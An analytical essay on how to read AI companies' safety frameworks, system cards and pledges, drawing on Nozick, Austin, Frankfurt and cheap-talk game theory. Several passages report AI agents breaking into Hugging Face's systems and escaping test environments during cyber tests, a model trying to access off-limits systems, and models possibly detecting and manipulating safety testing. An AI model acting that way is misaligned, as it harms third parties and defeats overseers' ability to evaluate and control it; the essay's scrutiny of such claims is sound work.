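# Signalling and truth-tracking in AI companies' safety statements

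## What AI companies publish about safety, and for whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish a great deal about how dangerous those models might be. They issue policies on how they will test for severe risks, reports on what the tests found, joint pledges with rivals and governments, and essays by their executives. The risks are mostly catastrophic, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. Most of this activity is voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law. Outsiders often disagree about how to interpret these statements, but they depend on them because only the companies hold the unreleased models and most of the test results.

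A case from April 2026 shows the disagreement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a long report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said in it that the model would not go on general release because of its "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, access to the model to find flaws in their software. The programmer Simon Willison thought the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, reports that the heads of America's biggest banks met the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve to discuss the model. In the same story David Sacks, who led President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that the world had to take the threat seriously and that Anthropic "has a history of scare tactics".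 Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared the announcement to building a bomb and then selling shelters, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

Sacks did not say that the announcement was false. A company can sell a dangerous product by telling the truth about it, so the dispute was largely about the announcement's purpose.

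### The kinds of statement

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for and manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic must post the new text by the day it takes effect. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

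Anthropic describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and the company runs most of the checks for breaches itself. Staff can report a breach anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on these reports, and about once a year a third party reviews whether the company followed its procedures. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. The lapse was trivial and the reason is fair, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

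A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a short *Safety overview* (2026) and the full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card covers attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards, false answers, obedience to restrictions, and how far humans can monitor its reasoning. It also has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research. While a framework is largely about future conduct, a card reports work already done, so it can be factually wrong, and outsiders can catch some errors by testing the released model. They cannot check other results. For instance, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of certain tests and that Astra never did, but the company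 ran those tests with the production safeguards off, and ordinary users cannot turn them off.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how large the overall risk from its models is and why it decided to proceed. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, even if it has released nothing new. Its own specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway. The public version is redacted, but at least 200 employees see the full text and could recognise if the public version were misleading.

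Companies make joint pledges at political events and seldom repeat them. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments on testing and security. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. A signatory cannot rewrite a joint pledge alone but can fail to act on it, and the Seoul pledge set no penalty for doing so. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework, along with IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose document covers AI that runs on its devices.

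Executives can publish essays and posts whenever they like, and can revise one with another. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He gave no measure of either pace. Statements supporting a pause are similarly vague, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove one false. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, notes that this support depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on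 verifiable terms, and that nobody has defined what would trigger the pause or end it.

People outside a company can act on a falsehood in its legal filings. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet requirements in California and the European Union. The company's legal department oversees changes to it and must reassess it at least once a year. Material changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days. California law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in the framework can also violate the statute. Share prospectuses are legal filings too, and investors misled by one can bring claims against the company. Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares.

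### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes seriously dangerous, and the safeguards that a model at that level needs. It then commits to holding the model back if those safeguards are missing. METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting a model's release in nine, and conditions for halting its development in eight.

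OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks is a good specimen because the company has since applied it. The Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release; one at the Critical level needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI means to release it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

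- It can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because of this doubt, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began to monitor every use of the model as an autonomous agent. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and, in the same post, that its safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released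 the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

The framework seems to have changed what OpenAI did, but it was not the only cause of the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required. Earlier in the summer, though, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cyber test. OpenAI had responded by stopping some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes from test environments within three weeks and asked whether the slowdown had come too late. It is unclear how much of the delay OpenAI would have accepted without a written threshold.

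OpenAI also made every judgement itself: that the model might be Critical, which safeguards it would then need, and that those safeguards were sufficient. In July, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that the company remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group and make its thresholds measurable.

Companies differ in how firmly they word the last part of the promise. In the texts METR compared, OpenAI says that it does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Since a revision in February 2026, Anthropic has made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal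 body at Google DeepMind has the power to stop a release against the executives' wishes.

The two comparisons differ on xAI. METR credited it with conditions for halting a release, but not for halting development. Half a year later, the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. METR was recording whether a framework contains a given element, and a framework can contain a clause that no one is required to act on.

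### The readers and their decisions

| Reader | What the reader decides on the strength of the statement |
|---|---|
| Regulators and legislators | Whether to write new rules, step in before a release, or leave the matter to the company |
| Customers | Whether to buy the model, and which of their systems to let it into |
| Investors | What the company is worth, and how likely delays and lawsuits are |
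| Recruits | Whether to take the job |
| The company's own staff | Whether to stay, and whether to object |
| Rivals | Whether to match a safeguard or a delay, or use the chance to get ahead |
| Safety researchers | Which claims to build on and which to test |

The same text usually reaches all of these people, who want different things from it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Investors learned of the delay while the company was preparing to sell them shares. To them, it meant both later revenue and an unusually strong next product. The Star's story about Mythos similarly observed that awe at the technology is good for Anthropic's business and would make the company more attractive on the stock market.

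A company sometimes writes partly for its own staff. Anthropic shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version. It says these goals "are not hard commitments". The idea is that a busy department will find it harder to neglect a goal in favour of commercial work if everyone has seen it. Anthropic also writes for its rivals. In 2024 it wrote that it hoped other companies would draw on its framework for their own, and in the 2026 text it argues that visible investment in safety by several developers could help to avoid a "race to the bottom".

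### From 2023 to late 2026

- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first safety framework.
- December 2023: OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework.
- May 2024: sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit.
- 2025: twelve companies publish or update frameworks, by the count of Bengio and colleagues. The versions that Future of Life Institute (2025) compared late in the year include OpenAI's from April, Meta's from July, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September.
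- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy and adds regular risk reports.
- May 2026: OpenAI adds its framework for legal compliance.
- August and September 2026: OpenAI delays Astra, then releases it as its first Critical model.

The twelve companies on METR's list are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and told the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge.

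The number of documents has grown steadily, but that is little indication of which ones change what a company does. In the same July review, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. A month later, OpenAI held back parts of its most capable model's development, citing a threshold from a framework it had first written in 2023. Both happened under voluntary policies that the companies could edit at will.

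## How a statement can track the truth, make a promise or serve as a signal

Suppose a company writes that its new model lacks a dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a virus. A reader can ask whether this is true, whether the company believes it, and whether the company would have written it even if it were false. Disputes about AI companies tend to confuse these questions. In the dispute over Mythos, Altman was talking about why Anthropic had spoken, while Willison was talking about whether Anthropic was right, so both men could be correct.

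The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that separates whether a statement tracks the truth from whether the speaker believes it. Stella, a creationist teacher, tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, but she teaches what she has read in the textbooks. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know the fact from her, because what she says depends on the textbooks, and the textbooks depend on the evidence. A sincere speaker can be a worse source. A company's head of safety might wholeheartedly believe that a model is harmless, never have run a test that could show otherwise, and be right by luck.

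### Truth-tracking

Whether someone would have said a thing anyway is a question about what would have happened if the facts had been different. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, used questions of this kind to define knowledge. On his account a person knows some claim, p, when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe it.
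4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

A true belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks" the truth. Condition 4 adds to the first two by excluding a certain kind of luck. In an example that Nozick borrows from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report that a dictator has died, and then all the country's media falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and still believes the truth. He would have believed the denials if he had heard them, so his belief does not track the truth.

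Condition 3 concerns only the situations closest to the real one. Henry, driving through ordinary countryside, sees a barn and believes it is a barn. If it had been something else, he would have noticed. If the district is also full of papier-mâché barns, Henry forms the same true belief about the same real barn, but he no longer knows that it is a barn. If it had not been a barn, it might well have been a fake, which would have fooled him.

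The conditions apply to a company's statements if "believe" is replaced with "say". Under condition 3, a statement tracks the truth if the company would have said something else had the facts been different. Condition 4 is useful when a reader has to interpret silence, because silence is weak evidence of bad news if the company might have kept quiet about good news too.

In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep showing its models to be safe from sabotage, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model can hide capability X from its testers, an honest company will report that the model lacks X whether or not it does. The report would be sincere and might be true, but it would not track the truth. If no current model can hide its abilities, the same tests and the same report are good evidence, but the company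 may not know whether that is the case.

Readers can also be unresponsive to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. Lackey and others argue that Quinn does not gain knowledge even when Kevin knows what he is talking about. Someone who dismisses every warning from an AI company as hype is as unresponsive to the facts as Quinn.

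### Assertions, predictions, intentions and promises

"The model lacks capability X" is an assertion about the present. Much of what companies publish is about the future and their own conduct, and truth is a less natural standard for it. In *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin treated speaking as a way of acting. He called utterances that commit the speaker to a course of action "commissives". They include promises, declarations of intention "which are not promises", and vaguer things he called espousals, such as siding with a cause. He also noticed that the word "shall" covers both intending and promising.

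In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle revised Austin's scheme with the help of an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list in a supermarket while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. At the till the two lists are identical. The detective's words should fit the world, so if he has written "bacon" and the man took pork chops, he can correct his list. The shopper is supposed to make the world fit his list, so if he brings home the wrong meat, he can't fix the mistake by rewriting the list.

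A system card is like the detective's list, and the promises in a safety framework are like the shopper's. A company can fix a mistake in a system card by correcting the card, but if it releases a model it promised to hold back, editing the framework does not undo the broken promise.

| Kind of statement | Example | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "The model lacks capability X." | The model has X. |
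| Prediction | "We expect our safeguards to prevent misuse of X." | Someone misuses X anyway. |
| Statement of intent | "We plan to hold back any model with X." | The company had no such plan. |
| Promise | "We will hold back any model with X." | The company releases one, whatever it had planned. |

A company that honestly planned to hold such models back and then changed its mind has broken its word if it made a promise, but not if it only stated an intention. Austin observes in *How to Do Things with Words* that people do not usually call a broken promise false; they say that it was void, given in bad faith or not carried out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a promise given in bad faith is an "abuse" of promising, but it is still a promise and binds the speaker.

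A speaker can withdraw an assertion alone, but normally only the person who received a promise can release the speaker from it. A useful check on a safety framework is therefore to ask who can release the company from it. Anthropic's board can approve a new text without the consent of anyone who relied on the old one. This makes the policy close to a statement of intent, even where it is worded as a promise. It differs slightly from one because Anthropic has to publish the change, and readers can hold the change against it.

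"We are committed to keeping dangerous models off the market" could be a prediction, a statement of the company's current intention, or a promise. The wording alone does not determine which, just as "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. A statement is easier to read as a promise if the company names a definite action and the condition that triggers it, and if somebody would be entitled to complain if the company did not follow through.

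Anthropic's policy of July 2026 mixes promises with other kinds of statement, sometimes within one cell of a table. The company promises that it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which are filters, access controls and security measures meant chiefly to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It then predicts that it will meet the stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot make guarantees". Elsewhere it says that it will "strive to avoid" lowering its safety goals just because it has failed to reach them, which is closer to a statement of intent. Anthropic was more explicit about such distinctions in October 2024, when it labelled its plans for future ASL-3 safeguards "non-binding descriptions".

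A company can also change a statement from one kind to another. In May 2025, Anthropic described its original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI on the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, points out that the company now undertakes only to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic had earlier presented some of them as its own commitments, so in Austin's terms those promises became espousals.

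Assertions also vary in how much the speaker has to defend. The *Speech Acts* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks asserting above conjecturing and guessing, in that order. Someone who asserts something must be able to answer "How do you know that?", while someone who conjectures needs only some reason and someone who guesses needs none. In its first statement about Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. That was a claim about the limits of its evidence, so the company could defend it without showing that the model had the ability.

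The later statement, that Astra was Critical, was also a ruling. Searle's example is an umpire who calls a player out. The call can be mistaken, but if it stands, the player is out for the purposes of the game. By classing Astra as Critical, OpenAI made a claim about the model and also placed it under the rules for Critical models. If it had wrongly classed the model as High, the lighter rules for High models would have applied. Unlike a neutral umpire, OpenAI has a stake in the ruling, because the model is its own.

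### Lying, bullshit and signalling

A speaker can ignore the truth without lying. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt uses "bullshit" to mean speech that comes from indifference to how things are. A liar must think he knows the truth, since he is trying to lead people away from it. A bullshitter may say something true, but he hides that he doesn't care whether it is. Frankfurt finds classic examples in advertising and public relations, where skilled people choose every word carefully. He also thinks bullshit is unavoidable when people have to talk about things they don't understand. AI executives are often in that position when they must say publicly what they will do about systems that don't exist yet.

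Frankfurt's definition of bullshit may be too narrow. A spokesman who dodges a question with a series of carefully checked truths seems to be bullshitting, although he cares whether each sentence is true. But a reader may not need to settle this question about the spokesman's mind. One company might tell the truth about a safe model and lie about a dangerous one, while another writes "our model is safe" without checking. Both would publish the same sentence whether or not the model was safe, so the sentence gives the reader no information about the model's safety.

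A statement can also serve as a signal, letting others infer something about the speaker beyond what the words literally say. A signal can be entirely honest. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result says something true about its model, and readers may also infer that it does not hide such results. Frankfurt describes a Fourth of July orator who says that the Founding Fathers had divine guidance. The orator wants his audience to think that he is a patriot and does not much care what they believe about the Founders. His speech is no evidence about the Founders, but it is fair evidence of his patriotism if unpatriotic people seldom give such speeches. The evidence is very weak if every candidate for office gives one.

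Calling a safety statement a signal is therefore not a criticism. The relevant questions are what quality it signals and whether companies without that quality would make the same statement. Economists' models of strategic communication address the incentives to send such signals, and the idea of "simulacra levels" concerns speech that has shifted from describing facts towards showing membership of a group.

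### The likelihood-ratio test

Nozick's conditions are either met or not, whereas evidence about companies comes in degrees. *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*, a collection of essays, includes a version by Sherri Roush that uses conditional probabilities instead. A standard statistical tool, the likelihood ratio, does a similar job here:

likelihood ratio = P(statement, if p is true) ÷ P(statement, if p is false)

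A reader multiplies their earlier odds on p by this ratio to get their new odds. If the ratio is 1, the statement should not change anyone's mind. Here p is what the company asserts or, if the statement is a promise, a fact about the company's future conduct, such as that it will hold back a dangerous model when it has one.

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half will hold back a dangerous model and half will not. Of the 100 that will, 95 promise to do so. Of the 100 that will not, 80 make the same promise, because it pleases customers and requires nothing of them for now. Companies that will hold back are therefore about 1.19 times as likely to make the promise as those that will not (0.95 ÷ 0.80). Of the 175 companies that promise, 95 keep their word, so hearing the promise should raise a reader's estimate that a company will hold back from 50% to 54%.

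Refusing to promise would be much more informative. Only 25 companies refuse, and 5 of them will hold the model back anyway, so a refusal lowers the probability that a company will hold the model back from 50% to 20%. A pledge that nearly every company makes is weak evidence, so it is more useful to look at which companies have not made it.

The promise would be more informative if fewer unreliable companies made it. If only 10 of them did, a promise would raise the probability to about 90%. If instead the last five reliable companies started promising and the 80 unreliable ones continued to, a promise would raise it only to 56%.

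The weak promise also does little to settle existing disagreements. A sceptic who gave the company a 20% chance of holding back should move to 23%, and an admirer who gave it 90% should move to 91%. Repeating the promise doesn't help much either. Five independent pieces of evidence of this strength would take an undecided reader from 50% to 70%, but five documents from one company are not independent, because whatever led an unreliable company to write the first would probably lead it to write the rest.

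These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, because few companies have yet had a model that their own rules required them to hold back.

### Some hard cases

A true statement can track the truth even when it benefits the speaker. Anthropic stood to gain from the belief that Mythos was formidable, but the announcement was still good evidence about Mythos if Anthropic would have described a weaker model more modestly. Readers have a reason to check this, because a company that profits from a claim has some reason to make it even when it is false. An outsider could compare the announcement with how Anthropic described its less capable models when it released them.

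A company can also sincerely make a promise that nobody could keep. The *Speech Acts* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a person cannot promise what both sides can plainly see is impossible, but the impossibility is often less obvious. Suppose a company promises that no government's spies will ever steal its model, when in fact no company could prevent this. The promise cannot help a reader identify companies that will succeed, because none will. It may still help identify those that will try, if companies with no interest in security seldom make it. The company would do better to promise specific precautions, which are within its power. Austin's "shall do my best to" would also be more honest than the original promise, though it is hard to say when someone has broken it.

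A vague claim such as "We take safety seriously" is a harder case because it is compatible with almost anything a company might do. Condition 3 concerns what the company would say if the claim were false, but there is no agreed situation in which it would be false. The claim cannot track the truth until someone specifies one. Vague wording, such as xAI's "may utilize", can still be evidence of what a company intends. If companies that intend to follow their procedures usually say so outright, a reader should think this intention less likely in a company that does not. The inference is weaker if cautious lawyers write this way for every company.

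### Whether motives matter

Outsiders do not need to know a company's motives to use the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the company makes a statement when the facts are one way with how often it does so when they are the other. This matters because outsiders cannot observe motives. They do not know why Anthropic withheld Mythos, and Anthropic's own staff may disagree about the reason. A company that tells the truth out of vanity or fear of a lawsuit has as good a ratio as one that tells it on principle.

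A harder version of the objection is that nobody can observe what a company would have said if the facts had been different, either. An outsider can only look for similar cases where the facts did differ: the same company's reports on other models, other companies' reports on similar models, and occasions when the truth was awkward. People can reasonably disagree about which cases are similar enough. Anthropic's admission that it once finished a round of tests three days late is some evidence that it reports small lapses. It is much weaker evidence of what the company would publish about a large lapse with a product launch at stake, because the company would then have far more reason to keep quiet.

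## What can be learned from statements that cost nothing

Outsiders cannot see what a company would have said if the facts had been different, but they can often work out what it would have had reason to say. Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, that nobody can verify and that bind nobody. A company's claim that its unreleased model is safe is cheap talk if no outsider can test the model and the company faces no penalty for being wrong. In the standard model, even a speaker with something to gain can convey some information, provided that the speaker's bias is small and the message is vague.

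### A biased speaker and a reader who knows it

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a game in which a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, which has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, whatever the fact is. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose the sender is an AI company, the fact is how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the receiver is a reader deciding how far to trust the model. Before the company speaks, the reader thinks every level of safety equally likely. The reader wants trust to equal safety, while the company wants trust to exceed safety by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the trust it wants and the trust that results:

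reader's loss = (trust − safety)²

company's loss = (trust − safety − b)²

Let b be 0.1. A company whose model has a safety of 0.5 would like the reader's trust to be 0.6. If the reader took exact figures at face value, the company would claim 0.6. If the reader subtracted 0.1 from every claim, the company would claim 0.7. No discount works, because the company can always raise its claim by the same amount.

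Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that this argument only rules out precise messages. If the reader will only believe one of a few things, even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the company. With a bias of 0.1, two messages can still be credible. The company says "low" if safety is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The reader then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

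A company at exactly 0.3 wants trust of 0.4. Saying "low" gets it 0.15 and saying "high" gets it 0.65, which are equally far from 0.4, so it is indifferent. A company at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". Every company above 0.3 prefers to say "high". No company gains by lying, and the reader has no reason to respond differently, so this is an equilibrium.

The same reasoning gives the dividing line for other biases. If the line is at x, the two levels of trust are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and a company at x must want a level exactly halfway between them:

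x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.2, the line falls to 0.1, so only companies in the bottom tenth of the scale admit to a problem. The line reaches zero at a bias of 0.25. At that bias or any larger one, no company says "low", so the reader learns nothing and sets trust at 0.5 for everyone.

Smaller biases allow finer distinctions. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, derives the general rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8 of a scale of length 1. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only the range in which the truth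 lies.

Bad news is therefore more precise than good news. "Low" places a company within a range 0.3 wide, and "high" within one 0.7 wide. A company at 0.95 gets the same trust as one at 0.35, and it cannot gain more by saying something else, because the weaker company would say the same thing.

The bias also gains the company no extra trust on average. Trust averages 0.5 across all companies, the same as the average level of safety, because the reader allows for the exaggeration. Less precise reports hurt the company too. Its average loss is about 0.041, and would fall to 0.01 if it had to report the exact truth. Even a company that wants more trust than it deserves can therefore have a selfish reason to welcome an auditor.

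The cut-off at 0.25 applies only to a single message. Wolitzky describes a result by Krishna and Morgan in which the two sides talk more than once and leave part of the conversation to chance. With a bias of 0.1, the company first says whether its safety is below 0.2. If it is not, a public lottery gives the company a 5 in 9 chance to say whether it is below 0.4. The least safe companies admit this at the start because they don't want to risk getting far more trust than they want. The conversation reduces the reader's average squared error only slightly, from about 0.031 to 0.030. But Krishna and Morgan also found that conversation can convey something at biases between 0.25 and about 0.35, where a single message conveys nothing.

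### Babbling, and when readers believe cheap talk

Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which statements carry no information, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. If the reader ignores the company's statements, the company has no reason to choose them with care, and if the statements carry no information, the reader is right to ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when the company and the reader want exactly the same thing.

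Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd in that case. They imagine Sally applying to a firm with one demanding job and one easy job. If she is able, the easy job would bore her, and if she is not, the demanding one would overwhelm her. So she will tell the firm whether she is able, and the firm will believe her. People who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it regardless of her ability, the firm learns nothing from her claim to be able.

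One test of a statement's credibility is whether it is "self-signaling", meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. "Our model is safe" fails, because a company with an unsafe model would also want people to believe it. "Our model has a flaw, so keep it away from your payment systems" usually passes, because a company with a sound model would lose sales by saying so.

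Anthropic's warning about Mythos is harder to classify. A company with an ordinary model would not want customers to think the model was unsafe, but it might well want banks and investors to think it was powerful, and the warning conveyed both. Sacks and Altman in effect said that the warning failed the test. Whether they were right depends on whether a false warning would have gained Anthropic more in prestige than it lost in delayed sales and government attention.

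Talk also doesn't always reveal as much as it could. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and the firm will pay her more as a manager if she keeps this to herself. In theory, there is an equilibrium in which she reveals the answer, but it requires the firm to interpret "I won't tell you" as naming one of the tasks. Any real firm would understand that she was refusing to answer. Companies can likewise decline to comment, and readers will understand that they have declined.

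### Investors and regulators in the same audience

AI companies usually address several groups at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two facts is true and two receivers who each choose between two actions. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver.

Suppose a company knows whether its new model is powerful or modest. Investors put in more money if they think the model is powerful, and regulators impose stricter rules if they think so. The invented figures below show how much the company gains or loses when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

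| The truth | Investors believe it | Regulators believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is powerful | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The model is modest | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A company would overstate its model's power if it spoke only to investors and understate it if it spoke only to regulators. In public it has to tell both groups the same thing, and honesty is in its interest whether the model is modest or powerful. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from its union.

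Mutual discipline depends on the sizes of the temptations as well as on their being opposite. In the table, a company with a modest model gains only 1 by deceiving investors, perhaps because customers would soon find out. If it gained 3, it would publicly call the model powerful and accept the stricter rules. If strict rules cost a company with a powerful model 4 instead of 2, it would publicly call the model modest.

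Silence may be better still for the company. If investors who hear nothing assume that the model is powerful, and regulators who hear nothing assume that it is modest, silence is worth 3 to a company with a powerful model and 2 to one with a modest model. Honesty is worth 1 to each. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who will promote one of two employees. Both may stay as long as neither knows who will be promoted, so the boss prefers to say nothing.

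A mixed audience adds less credibility to claims about safety than to claims about power. Investors and regulators both like to hear that a company's safeguards work, so the temptation to exaggerate to one group reinforces the temptation to exaggerate to the other.

A second audience can also silence a company that would have been honest in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. A company that finds a hole in its safeguards might tell a regulator who could help close it, but say nothing in public because its investors would hear. They compare this to a letter of recommendation, which may be less frank if the candidate will read it. This is a good argument for letting companies report some problems to governments in confidence.

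In their model, a sender who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. This result depends on there being only two possible facts. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three and found cases in which the sender can convey information in private but can't say anything credible in public.

### Reputation

A company that speaks every few months has a record to protect. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by conduct. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also examined when a speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation.

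An unscrupulous company may build a long honest record before it tells a profitable lie. Suppose a reputation for honesty is worth 1 a year to the company, and it values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. Its reputation in all future years is then worth 9. If readers are certain to discover any lie and never trust the company again, it will tell the truth until a lie would gain it more than 9. If the chance of discovery is one in three, it will lie for anything above 3.

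A company that lies only when the temptation is large enough has the same record as an honest company until that temptation arrives. Twenty accurate reports on minor matters therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they don't help readers tell the two apart. The reports may even make the eventual lie more profitable, because more people will believe it.

Reputation does least to keep a company honest when its statements are rarely tested and the stakes are high. Readers have few earlier cases with similar stakes to learn from, and the company can gain more from one lie than it would later lose. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects its next model to put it out of its rivals' reach, also has less to lose if people stop trusting it. Readers can partly protect themselves by not relying on a company's word when a lie would be worth more to it than its reputation.

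It also matters what a company has a reputation for. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, consider players who build a reputation for doing what they announced, rather than for taking a particular action. A company that announces a hasty release and carries it out has kept its word, but this isn't evidence that it is careful.

### What people do in experiments

In laboratories, people tell the truth more often than these models imply. The economist Uri Gneezy found in 2005 that his subjects deceived others mainly when they gained a lot by it or did little harm, according to *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013). Battigalli and colleagues argue that guilt can explain this pattern. A fixed dislike of lying would not explain it, since the size of the other person's loss would then make no difference.

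Cai and Wang (2006) tested the Sobel and Crawford model in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9. Messages became less informative as the sender's bias grew, as the model predicts. But they still conveyed some information when the bias was so large that the model predicts they would convey none, and receivers relied on them more than they should have.

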